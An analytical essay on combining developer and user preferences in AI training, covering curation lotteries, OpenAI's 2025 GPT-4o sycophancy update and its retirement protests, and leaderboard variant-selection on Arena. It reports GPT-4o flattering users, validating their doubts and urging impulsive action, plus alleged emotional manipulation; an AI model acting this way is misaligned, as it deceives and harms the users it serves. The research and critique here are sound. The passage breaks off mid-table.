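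Suppose the possible outputs are A, D and a compromise worth 0.55 to each party, and q is 50%. The model ends up producing A half the time and D half the time, which gives each party 0.5 on average. This outcome is Pareto-dominated, because the compromise would have given each party 0.55 every time. If the parties had selected in turn, the compromise would have won, because its rewards add up to 1.1, while those of A and D each add up to 1.

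The compromise loses because selection depends on e^r, which rises faster than r. When A and D each have half of the outputs, the average of e^r is (2.72 + 1) / 2, or 1.86, for both parties. For the compromise, it is e^0.55, or 1.73, so the compromise's share falls by about 7% per round. A compromise with a reward above 0.62 for each party would replace A and D completely, since e^0.62 is 1.86.

C is worth 0.9 to each party and easily passes. If all four outputs start at 25% and q is 50%, C makes up 80% of the outputs after ten rounds and eventually all of them. When the parties take turns, it makes up 99% after ten rounds. C takes over whenever q is between about 15% and 81%. B displaces it only if q is above 90%, and D only if q is below 6%. The model mixes C with B when q is between about 81% and 90%, and C with D when q is between 6% and about 15%.

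Compromise is harder to reach when the selectors choose more consistently. Multiplying every reward by seven would leave both parties' rankings unchanged, but they would choose their favourites much more reliably. The model would then stop producing C and produce B and D about equally often. In the original units, the developer would get an average of 0.5 and the community 0.65, although C would have given each of them 0.9.

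For an individual customer, a mixture of A and D means the assistant sometimes recommends the cheaper flight without an ad and sometimes doesn't mention that flight. Falahati and colleagues prove that the variation in each party's reward stays above zero, and present this as evidence that the model stays diverse. But some of that variation is between good and bad service. Variety is more attractive for pictures, where users can ignore the styles they don't like.

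### The Nash bargaining result

Falahati and colleagues also describe the final mixture as a fair bargain. In 1950, John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Each person's gain is what they get from the agreement minus what they would get if the talks failed (the disagreement point). The weighted version raises the developer's gain to the power q and the community's to the power 1 − q before multiplying them, so a higher q favours the developer.

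The paper applies this to mixtures of two sets of outputs, the developer's favourites and the community's. It sets the developer's disagreement point at what the developer would get if the model produced only the community's favourites, and does the reverse for the community. If the developer's favourites make up a share α of the mixture, the developer's gain is proportional to α and the community's to 1 − α. The weighted product is therefore proportional to

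α^q · (1 − α)^(1−q)

and this is highest when α equals q. As leakage disappears, the training loop approaches the same mixture.

The mathematics is correct, but it gives limited support to the idea that the mixture is fair. The proof doesn't use the training loop, so the result would hold for any lottery that picked the developer's favourites with probability q. The proof also compares only mixtures of the two parties' favourites. If the bargain could include the compromise worth 0.55 to each party, the training loop would still keep A and D, but an equal-weight Nash solution would choose the compromise over half A and half D, because the product of the two parties' utilities would be about 0.30 instead of 0.25.

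The choice of disagreement points also matters, because each party's position in a real negotiation depends on what it could do without the other. Suppose the developer could fall back on an older product worth 0.4 to it, while the community would get nothing. With equal weights, the Nash solution on the line between A and D would give A a share of 70%. The lottery would still give A 50%, because q doesn't change when a party's alternatives improve.

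With large pools, the loop does maximise a different product, Z₁^q · Z₂^(1−q), where Z₁ and Z₂ are again the two parties' averages of e^r. The update has the same form as an algorithm that Thomas Cover published in 1984 for choosing investments, and his convergence proof carries over when the number of outputs is finite. This product explains the threshold of 0.62. An even mix of A and D gives both parties an average e^r of 1.86, so a compromise has to give them a reward above ln 1.86 ≈ 0.62. Parties that care only about their average reward have no reason to want this product maximised.

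### Points, photographs and text

In the paper's simplest experiment, outputs are points in a plane. One party wants points near (2, 2), the other wants points near (8, 8), and each party's reward is minus the squared distance from its target. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers selected 500 points, each from a pool of 100, and fitted bell-shaped clusters to them, using one cluster for the first ten rounds and allowing two after that. The points ended up near both targets when q was 50%, but gathered around one target when only a single reward was used.

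An equal mixture of the two targets gives each party an average reward of −36, while the midpoint between them gives each −18. The experiment therefore shows that the lottery preserves variety but can leave both parties worse off than the midpoint would.

As the researchers moved the targets closer together, the two clusters merged into a single compromise at a distance of around 2. An independent calculation for large pools and standard Bradley-Terry selection shows a similar pattern, with everything ending up at the midpoint below a distance of about 1.4. In that calculation, the surviving points are already within 0.05 of the two targets at a distance of 2. The outputs therefore settle on a compromise unless the disagreement is large enough to split them into two groups.

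The next experiment used the CIFAR-10 set-up from the previous section, with a reward for each of two classes. The researchers ran it for 25 rounds and measured variety by class entropy, which is 0 if the model produces only one class and 2.30 if it produces all ten equally often. They also reported the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The third column below is an independent calculation of the entropy if the two rewarded classes had shares of exactly q and 1 − q.

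| q | Class entropy | Entropy expected from q | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.33 | 90.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.50 | 85.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.61 | 83.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.791 | 0.67 | 80.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.098 | 0.69 | 77.6 |

Equal chances clearly preserved more variety than a single reward. But with q at 0.3, the model was almost as uniform as with one reward. If leakage was small, the less favoured class should have kept about 30% of the output. A minimum selection probability, like the one calculated above, would explain this, and either weak rewards or small pools could produce such a minimum. At q = 0.5, the entropy was higher than two classes alone could give, so the classifier was still finding other classes in the output after 25 rounds.

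FID improved more steadily, falling to 35.9 when the researchers chose among five rewards with equal probability. Part of this improvement probably comes from the wider range of classes, since FID is worse when a model leaves out kinds of images found in the real collection.

The most realistic test used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses, and the researchers used Bradley-Terry selection to pick among them, then trained the model on the picks. One reward came from a model that scores helpfulness and the other from a model that detects unsafe text. Using only the helpfulness reward reduced safety, and using only the safety reward reduced helpfulness. An equal lottery between the two rewards kept both qualities at competitive levels, according to Falahati and colleagues. The lottery also led to more varied word pairs in the text,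 scoring about 0.60 on a measure of that variety, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for the single rewards.

The model could have achieved these good average scores by learning to write replies that were both helpful and safe, just as C suits both parties, or by producing a mixture of helpful but unsafe replies and safe but useless ones. Counting the replies that scored well on both measures would help to show which happened. The experiment also used automatic scorers in place of a company and its customers, so it doesn't test how real users would select.

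### Setting q

The lottery treats the parties equally only if someone sets q to 50%. Falahati and colleagues write that q could represent the relative size of two groups of users or a policy choice about how much influence each preference should have. Group size doesn't help much in choosing q for a developer and its community, because the developer could count as one rater among millions or as one of two parties. The mathematics describes what follows from each value of q but gives no reason to prefer one.

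The developer would probably set q, because it runs the training. It could also change q later or skip some of the draws, which users would find hard to detect from the model's outputs. If C is available, small changes in q do no harm because C wins anyway, but if only A and D are available, reducing the community's chance of making the selection from 50% to 25% removes D from the model. A promise to give users a fixed share of the selections therefore matters much more when C is unavailable.

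Even a fair lottery with q at 50% can leave the developer with nearly all the power. Suppose the developer uses a program that accepts only A and B, while users choose with the rewards in the table. By an independent calculation, the model ends up producing B 99% of the time and D 1%. Users' choices between B and D are fairly inconsistent, because their rewards differ by only 0.7, so they often pick B themselves. The program never picks D. The developer gets 0.99 and the community about 0.31, although each makes half of the selections. (This also gives a party a reason to exaggerate how strongly it feels.)

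To share power equally, the parties would have to agree on both q and how strictly each of them selects. The developer could, for example, use its program only to score outputs and then pick among them by Bradley-Terry selection at a fixed strength. Users could not set how consistently they choose, but the developer could estimate their consistency from past comparisons and adjust for it. The developer would still have to decide how to compare the two parties' strengths, which is the problem of common units from the first section.

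### When models train on each other's outputs

So far, each model has learned only from its own outputs and perhaps some fresh data. But text and images from one company's model often end up on the web, where another company may collect them. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's. Some of the generated data is curated, meaning that people selected it, and the two models' users may have different preferences. Zhang and colleagues ask what happens in the long run if one model's training set includes more curated data.

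More curation improves the result when there is only one model and its users select according to the same reward that measures success. With two models, more curation can make the result worse, partly because some of the curated data comes from the other model and may reflect preferences that conflict with those of the first model's users. Zhang and colleagues prove that more curation can do harm even when the curated data pushes the first model in a direction its users like, because the change affects the other model, which in turn affects the first.

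A small numerical example shows how. Suppose a caption model learns from an image model and the other way round. Curation makes the captions 1 unit more accurate but also 1 unit less detailed. Less detailed captions lead to worse images, which in turn lead to less accurate captions. Say that every unit of detail comes back as 0.6 units of accuracy and 0.5 units of detail, and every unit of accuracy comes back as 0.6 units of detail. When the system settles, the changes in accuracy (x) and detail (y) satisfy

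x = 1 + 0.6y and y = −1 + 0.6x + 0.5y

The solution is x = −0.71 and y = −2.86. Curation directly improved accuracy but eventually reduced it, because the image model kept reintroducing the loss of detail.

These numbers replace those in a similar example by Zhang and colleagues, in which accuracy falls by 0.5. Their algebra is right, but an independent check found that disturbances grow by about 28% per round, so their system would never settle. With the new numbers, the system settles and shows the same kind of reversal. Zhang and colleagues also prove that two such models settle if their training sets contain enough real data, and that the effect of generated data on alignment is then at most proportional to its share of the training data.

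In an experiment with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers found that adding curated data could raise or lower a model's reward, depending on how much of its generated data came from the other model. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Half of each model's training data was curated and half was real. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's 8,000 training examples, which raised the curated share from 50% to 60%. This raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in one setting where the share was larger. When both models relied mainly on each other's data, neither achieved high rewards, and more curation made little difference.

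Zhang and colleagues describe these experiments as stress tests. The rewards depended mostly on colour, and many of the final images were nearly a single colour, with no recognisable object. The results show that more curation doesn't always help, but not how often it backfires in commercial systems. The addition also reduced the share of real images from 50% to 40%, so the comparison changes two things at once.

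The two-model results mean that a developer and its community may not settle who influences the model by agreeing on q within one training loop. If the travel company's assistant learns partly from a competitor's replies, the competitor and its customers also have some influence, so giving the company's own customers more selections might help them less than expected.

The company might also fail to notice the competitor's influence. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one small language model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, using only data from the other model's task. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other task's texts improved. A test limited to flights could likewise miss changes in how the travel assistant answers questions about hotels.

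## Adding user ratings to the training reward: GPT-4o in 2025

A developer can also combine its own preferences with its users' before anyone selects outputs, by adding users' ratings to the training reward. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily (sycophancy). OpenAI withdrew it within days and then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

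### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains a new version. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and trains it to imitate good responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's responses by combining several reward signals. In choosing these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

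The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI now believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account reports a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase in sycophancy the ratings caused.

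Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's test datasets, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

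The A/B test was a poor check on the new training signal because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. If training teaches a model to earn more thumbs-ups, the model will do better on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Users' ratings influenced both the training of the update and the decision to release it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

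OpenAI gave a simpler first explanation earlier that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That post also described thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally teaches models to apply the Model Spec, whereas the longer account presents the ratings signal as new. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

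### How the weights decide the outcome

The simplest way to combine two rewards is a weighted sum:

total = (1 − w) × developer's reward + w × community's reward

The weight w runs from 0, where only the developer's reward counts, to 1, where only the community's does. In the four-output example, A's total is 1 − w, B's is 1 − 0.7w, C's is always 0.9, and D's is w.

| Community's weight | Winner | Developer's reward | Community's reward |
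|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and B tie | 1 | 0 or 0.3 |
| Above 0, up to about 0.14 | B | 1 | 0.3 |
| About 0.14 to 0.9 | C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.9 | D | 0 | 1 |

Most changes in w have no effect. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples the community's weight, and C still wins. But when w rises from 0.89 to 0.91, the developer loses 0.9 and the community gains only 0.1.

Because of these thresholds, changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose w is 0.8 and the developer tests two changes that each raise it by 0.06. C still wins with either change alone, but both together raise w to 0.92, and D wins. OpenAI explained the April update in a similar way, although its actual reward has more than two parts and it published none of the weights.

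A developer can also weaken the influence of its own reward by adding other signals, even if it keeps its own at full strength. If it adds λ times the community's reward to its own, the outputs rank exactly as they would in a weighted sum with w = λ / (1 + λ). Adding one sixth of the community's reward is enough for C to tie with B. When several new signals favour the same kind of answer, their effects add up.

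The shift is less abrupt in actual training than in the table, because training limits how far the model can move from its starting point. In the formula from the first section, β is the strength of optimisation. If the four outputs start out equally likely and β is 5, raising w from 0.89 to 0.91 increases D's share from 47% to 49%. If β is 500, the same change increases it from 0.7% to 99.3%. A developer that optimises harder can therefore turn a slight imbalance between the signals into a large change in behaviour, even without changing the weights.

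### Immediate approval and considered interests

The calculation so far assumes that ratings reflect what each reply is worth to users, but users often can't know this when they rate a reply right after reading it. A customer who receives reply A, which recommends the sponsored flight and doesn't mention the cheaper one, may well be pleased with it unless they find out about the cheaper fare.

Suppose A's rating is 0.9 instead of its true value of 0, and the ratings for the other replies are accurate. With w at 0.5, the totals are 0.95 for A, 0.65 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.5 for D, so the assistant learns to give A, the worst reply for customers. If the company had ignored the ratings, A and B would have tied, and customers would have had some chance of seeing both prices. A has the highest total at every weight above 0 and below about 0.91, so giving users' clicks more weight within that range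 doesn't help users.

Flattery causes a similar problem. Users enjoy reading praise for a weak business plan, and they don't go back to change their rating when the plan loses money months later. OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That requires deciding how long to wait before measuring satisfaction and what counts as satisfaction, but neither account explains how OpenAI would do this.

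In the GPT-4o case, the developer's own signal had apparently been protecting users from answers that they rated highly. A developer's reward may still be an unreliable guide to its users' interests. OpenAI also judges whether a model is an improvement partly by how much people use it, and people may come back to a model because it flatters them. The "community's reward" in a real system therefore depends on which measurement the developer chooses, and this choice can matter more than the weight given to it.

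A rating also doesn't record the user's reason for giving it. One user may click thumbs-down because an answer is false, and another because it contradicted them. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) proposes that sycophancy may arise partly because training treats both complaints as the same signal. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, since the remark doesn't specify what went wrong.

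Asking raters to compare two answers has a similar weakness. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that raters choosing the "better" response mistake agreement with the user for quality, and that no amount of such data can solve the problem. More data of the same kind would not remove a consistent bias, but a developer could have raters check the facts before choosing, or correct for the bias during training, so the problem may be less permanent than the paper suggests.

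### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

The best-known evidence against relying on raters' preferences is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of comparison data released by Anthropic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that whether a response matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

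*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how such a bias in the comparisons leads to a biased reward and then a more agreeable model. An independent calculation with the Bradley-Terry formula shows that a small bias is enough. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is only 0.2, but the trained model agrees 88% of the time with β at 10 and 98% of the time with β at 20.

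The same paper proposes a correction that prevents training from increasing the model's agreement with users' stated views. Among the models that satisfy this limit, the correction selects the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. A developer using it would need a way to measure agreement and to ensure that the limit didn't also stop the model from agreeing more often with users who are right.

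However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and Zehr (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models at every major stage of training. Models that had learned to imitate example answers, but had not yet had preference training, scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the preference-trained versions. On average, they were about as sycophantic as the finished models.

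That is strong evidence about those three families, and it suggests that a developer could leave out users' ratings and still get a sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence about the April update, because OpenAI was comparing two versions of a product that had both been through every stage of training, and the newer one was noticeably more sycophantic. Preference training may have added little sycophancy to the open models, while a new signal based on live ratings added a lot to GPT-4o.

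Researchers also disagree partly because of how they measure sycophancy. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after the user expresses a different opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages*, which examined 13 versions of open models from before and after later training, points out that this rate depends both on how far the user's opinion moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer initially. Suppose one model gives its answer a probability of 55%, another gives its answer 90%, and the user's opinion divides the odds of that answer by e in both. The first model's probability falls to 31% and it changes its answer, while the second's falls to 77% and it keeps its answer. The test would count only the first as sycophantic, though the user had the same influence on both. According to the paper, later training changes how firmly models hold their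 answers far more than it changes how much users' opinions move them.

### Switching between rewards

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one signal can make up for any loss on another. Meta used a different method for Llama 2, a family of open models it released in 2023. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. If an answer's safety score was below 0.15, or Meta had marked the prompt as risky, training used the safety score. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. An answer with a very low safety score therefore could not earn a high reward by being helpful.

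The travel company could apply a similar switch, using its own reward unless a reply was worth less than 0.5 to customers, and the customers' reward otherwise. A would then score 0, B 0.3, C 0.9 and D 0, so C would win. Any cut-off above 0.3 and up to 1 gives the same result, so the switch is much less sensitive than the weighted sum is near its upper threshold. At a cut-off of 0.3 or lower, the company's own reward would count for B, and B would win.

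A switch only replaces one score with another, so it doesn't exclude anything. With a cut-off of 0.95, C fails the test but still wins, because its replacement score of 0.9 is higher than the 0 that D gets from the developer. A gate would have removed C and left only D. The switch also compares one party's scores with the other's, so the scores still need common units.

OpenAI could have used a switch against sycophancy only if it had a way to score sycophancy, and its release process in April 2025 included no such test. It began adding one after the rollback. It also said that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. The company's reviewers can therefore now veto a model that users rate highly.

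OpenAI's later statements describe what users' feedback changed but give little detail about how the company combined it with other signals. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* similarly credit feedback for the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant. The feedback might have entered the reward, or designers might have read complaints and adjusted the model. Without knowing the weights OpenAI gave these signals, nobody outside the company can work out where ChatGPT would fall in the table of thresholds.

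OpenAI has partly avoided having to combine preferences about tone. Its first account acknowledged that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and later versions of ChatGPT let people choose a style and adjust its warmth. Users who want a friendlier assistant can have one without imposing it on everyone else. OpenAI still decides which settings exist and how much they can change.

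### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, which gave users a way to influence the company other than through rating buttons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it, for example at work, with some posts doing both. One creative professional called losing it without notice a huge blow to business. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments, also includes requests to be allowed to choose the earlier model.

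Many posts objected to the loss of choice itself. Lai calls this loss a key catalyst of the protest, but the statistical test only measures whether posts describing a loss of choice also tend to talk about rights. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters wanted but not how common their view was.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage before deciding how long to offer it (ITHome, *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). OpenAI later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the older model's warmth. Protest brought GPT-4o back, which ratings could not have done, because a thumbs-down on GPT-5 can only change how OpenAI trains the next model.

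In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could override a user's restored choice of model and switch to another during sensitive or emotional conversations. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision.

| What users wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o back in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Restored it for paying users within days |
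| No switching to other models in sensitive conversations | Defended the switching as a safety measure and continued it |
| A warmer style in newer models | Added settings for tone and warmth |
| No retirement in February 2026 | Retired it on the announced date |
| Public release of the model's weights, or a promise not to delete them | Had not responded by October 2026, according to ITHome |

The protesters wanted more than access. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% wanted continued access to GPT-4o, a fifth wanted more control over the choice of model, and 1% asked for compensation or similar remedies. These shares are approximate because Wu used a language model (GPT-4o mini)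 to classify the posts and has not finished checking how reliably it identified demands.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't say which users it had counted. If one user in twenty had access to the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. A usage count also gives the same weight to someone who relies on a model every day as to someone who hardly notices which model answers.

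Users had less leverage in 2026 than in August 2025. The first removal came without a transition period and affected many paying customers at once, but by January most people had moved to newer models. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026). Business, enterprise and education customers, but not ordinary subscribers, kept GPT-4o in their customised assistants for seven more weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

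Other companies' software can still use some versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining dated versions of the main model on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require a shorter period.

Not everyone accepts that the campaign shows what is good for users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it had shaped their behaviour, and that the movement to save it was evidence of the problem. This resembles the models of changing preferences discussed earlier, in which users come to want what the system already produces. But taken alone, the argument would let a developer dismiss almost any attachment to its products. It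 also fits some protesters better than others, because a person who has built a workflow around a model loses something real when it disappears. People who have explained their reasons publicly for more than a year have probably thought about what they want more carefully than someone clicking a thumbs-up.

By 11 October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available. A petition asking OpenAI to release the model's weights for preservation and non-commercial research had only 472 signatures. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group also asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, which predates the sycophantic update. It pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But those categories don't cover emotional dependence, and several lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o manipulated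 users' emotions in long conversations. If OpenAI released the weights, users could run the model without the company's permission, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw it or change how it treats vulnerable people.

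## Public votes on models the developer has pre-selected: the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a public leaderboard for AI models, where people also vote on versions that have not been released. A developer can look at the results before deciding which version to publish, whereas the campaign to save GPT-4o started only after OpenAI had removed the model. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. It combines the votes of a very large and varied group of people into one score per model. The scores depend on which models developers enter and how Arena adds up the votes.

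### How votes become scores

A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer or declares a tie. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, much as a developer does when training a reward model, but it scores whole models instead of single answers. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the votes, and one 20 points ahead about 53%.

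Arena also adjusts the scores. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced a version of the ranking that corrects for an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both. The left-hand bias is clearly an error, but some users may want long answers with headings, so correcting for style is partly a decision about which preferences should count.

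Some of Arena's newer rankings don't rely on votes alone. Its ranking of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces and how often they express disapproval.

### Choosing what the public votes on

A developer close to a release usually has several candidate versions. It can enter them on Arena under code names, look at their scores and publish only one. The developer therefore selects among versions both before and after the public votes.

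Suppose the four outputs in the example are four versions of the travel company's assistant. If the company enters only A and B, B wins with 57% of the votes, and customers get 0.3. C would beat B with 65% of the votes, but the company can leave C out. The public chooses only among the versions the company enters, as in the curation game when the developer selects first.

The leaderboard does give the company a reason to enter C, because a high rank attracts customers and press coverage. If C's better rank is worth more than 0.1 to the company, C becomes its best choice too. But the company could also get that rank by entering C and then releasing B.

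Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it released its open model Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison at first took this version for the model that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the version to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving it and promised to update their policies.

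The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd, and warned that the differences between scores were often marginal. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. Even so, people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that voters had liked.

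### The best of 27 variants

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. The total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. They found ten private models from Google and none from academic labs.

Testing many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Each score contains error because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the developer can publish the luckiest variant. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 27 equal variants will on average score two standard deviations above its true level. With 1,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation is about 11 points by an independent calculation, so the winner's score would be about 22 points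 too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with models from Cohere, where many of them worked. They entered the same version of Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct: two identical models with margins that wide would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer can still benefit from noise if it can publish the higher score and discard the lower one. The margins for the two larger models also overlap, so their scores don't show how much of the 38-point gap between them was real.

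The two sides disagreed more about how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that such simulations depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. The calculation above gives 14 points for that case, which supports Arena's estimate of the part of the gain that comes from luck.

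New votes remove only the part of the advantage that comes from luck. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the measurement error is 11 points as before. The best variant would then score about 37 points above the average. About 13 of those points would be luck, and the other 24 would remain however many people voted. Arena considers this a benefit because its tests help developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are finding the models that suit Arena's voters. Both can be right about the 24 points, because visitors vote on an immediate impression, as ChatGPT users did when they rated GPT-4o.

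Private tests also give developers data for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment still suggests that a developer can train for the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write without improving the model much elsewhere.

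Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product, so neither side was neutral.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The right-hand column below comes from Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena sends the results for unreleased models only to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing |
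| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test multiple variants if Arena has capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Show the pairs whose ranking is least certain more often | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has therefore become more open about which models it retires but still lets developers choose among private results. Once Arena begins testing a publicly available model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A developer that wants to choose among its results can test privately before the release.

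The rules do more to prevent another case like Maverick. A developer that wants its model on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April 2026 policy also let developers choose a system prompt for the test, but the October version no longer mentions this option.

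If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough, or whether the earlier votes still count afterwards. If Arena kept 1,000 votes that had inflated the score by luck and added 2,000 new ones, the 22-point error would shrink to about 7. Dropping the earlier votes would remove it.

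### How Bradley-Terry scores settle disagreements

Even without private testing, someone has to decide what a single score should mean when voters disagree. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model implicitly settles this, and a theorem reviewed by Halpern and colleagues describes the result.

A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The best-fitting rewards rank responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores if those rewards are finite, the developer knows exactly what share of raters prefers each response to each other one, and training can give each response any reward, independently of the others.

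Training adjusts each response's reward until its predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. (A comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie.) Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of alternatives, so the rewards must rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

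Suppose 55% of voters rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X wins | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Y wins | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
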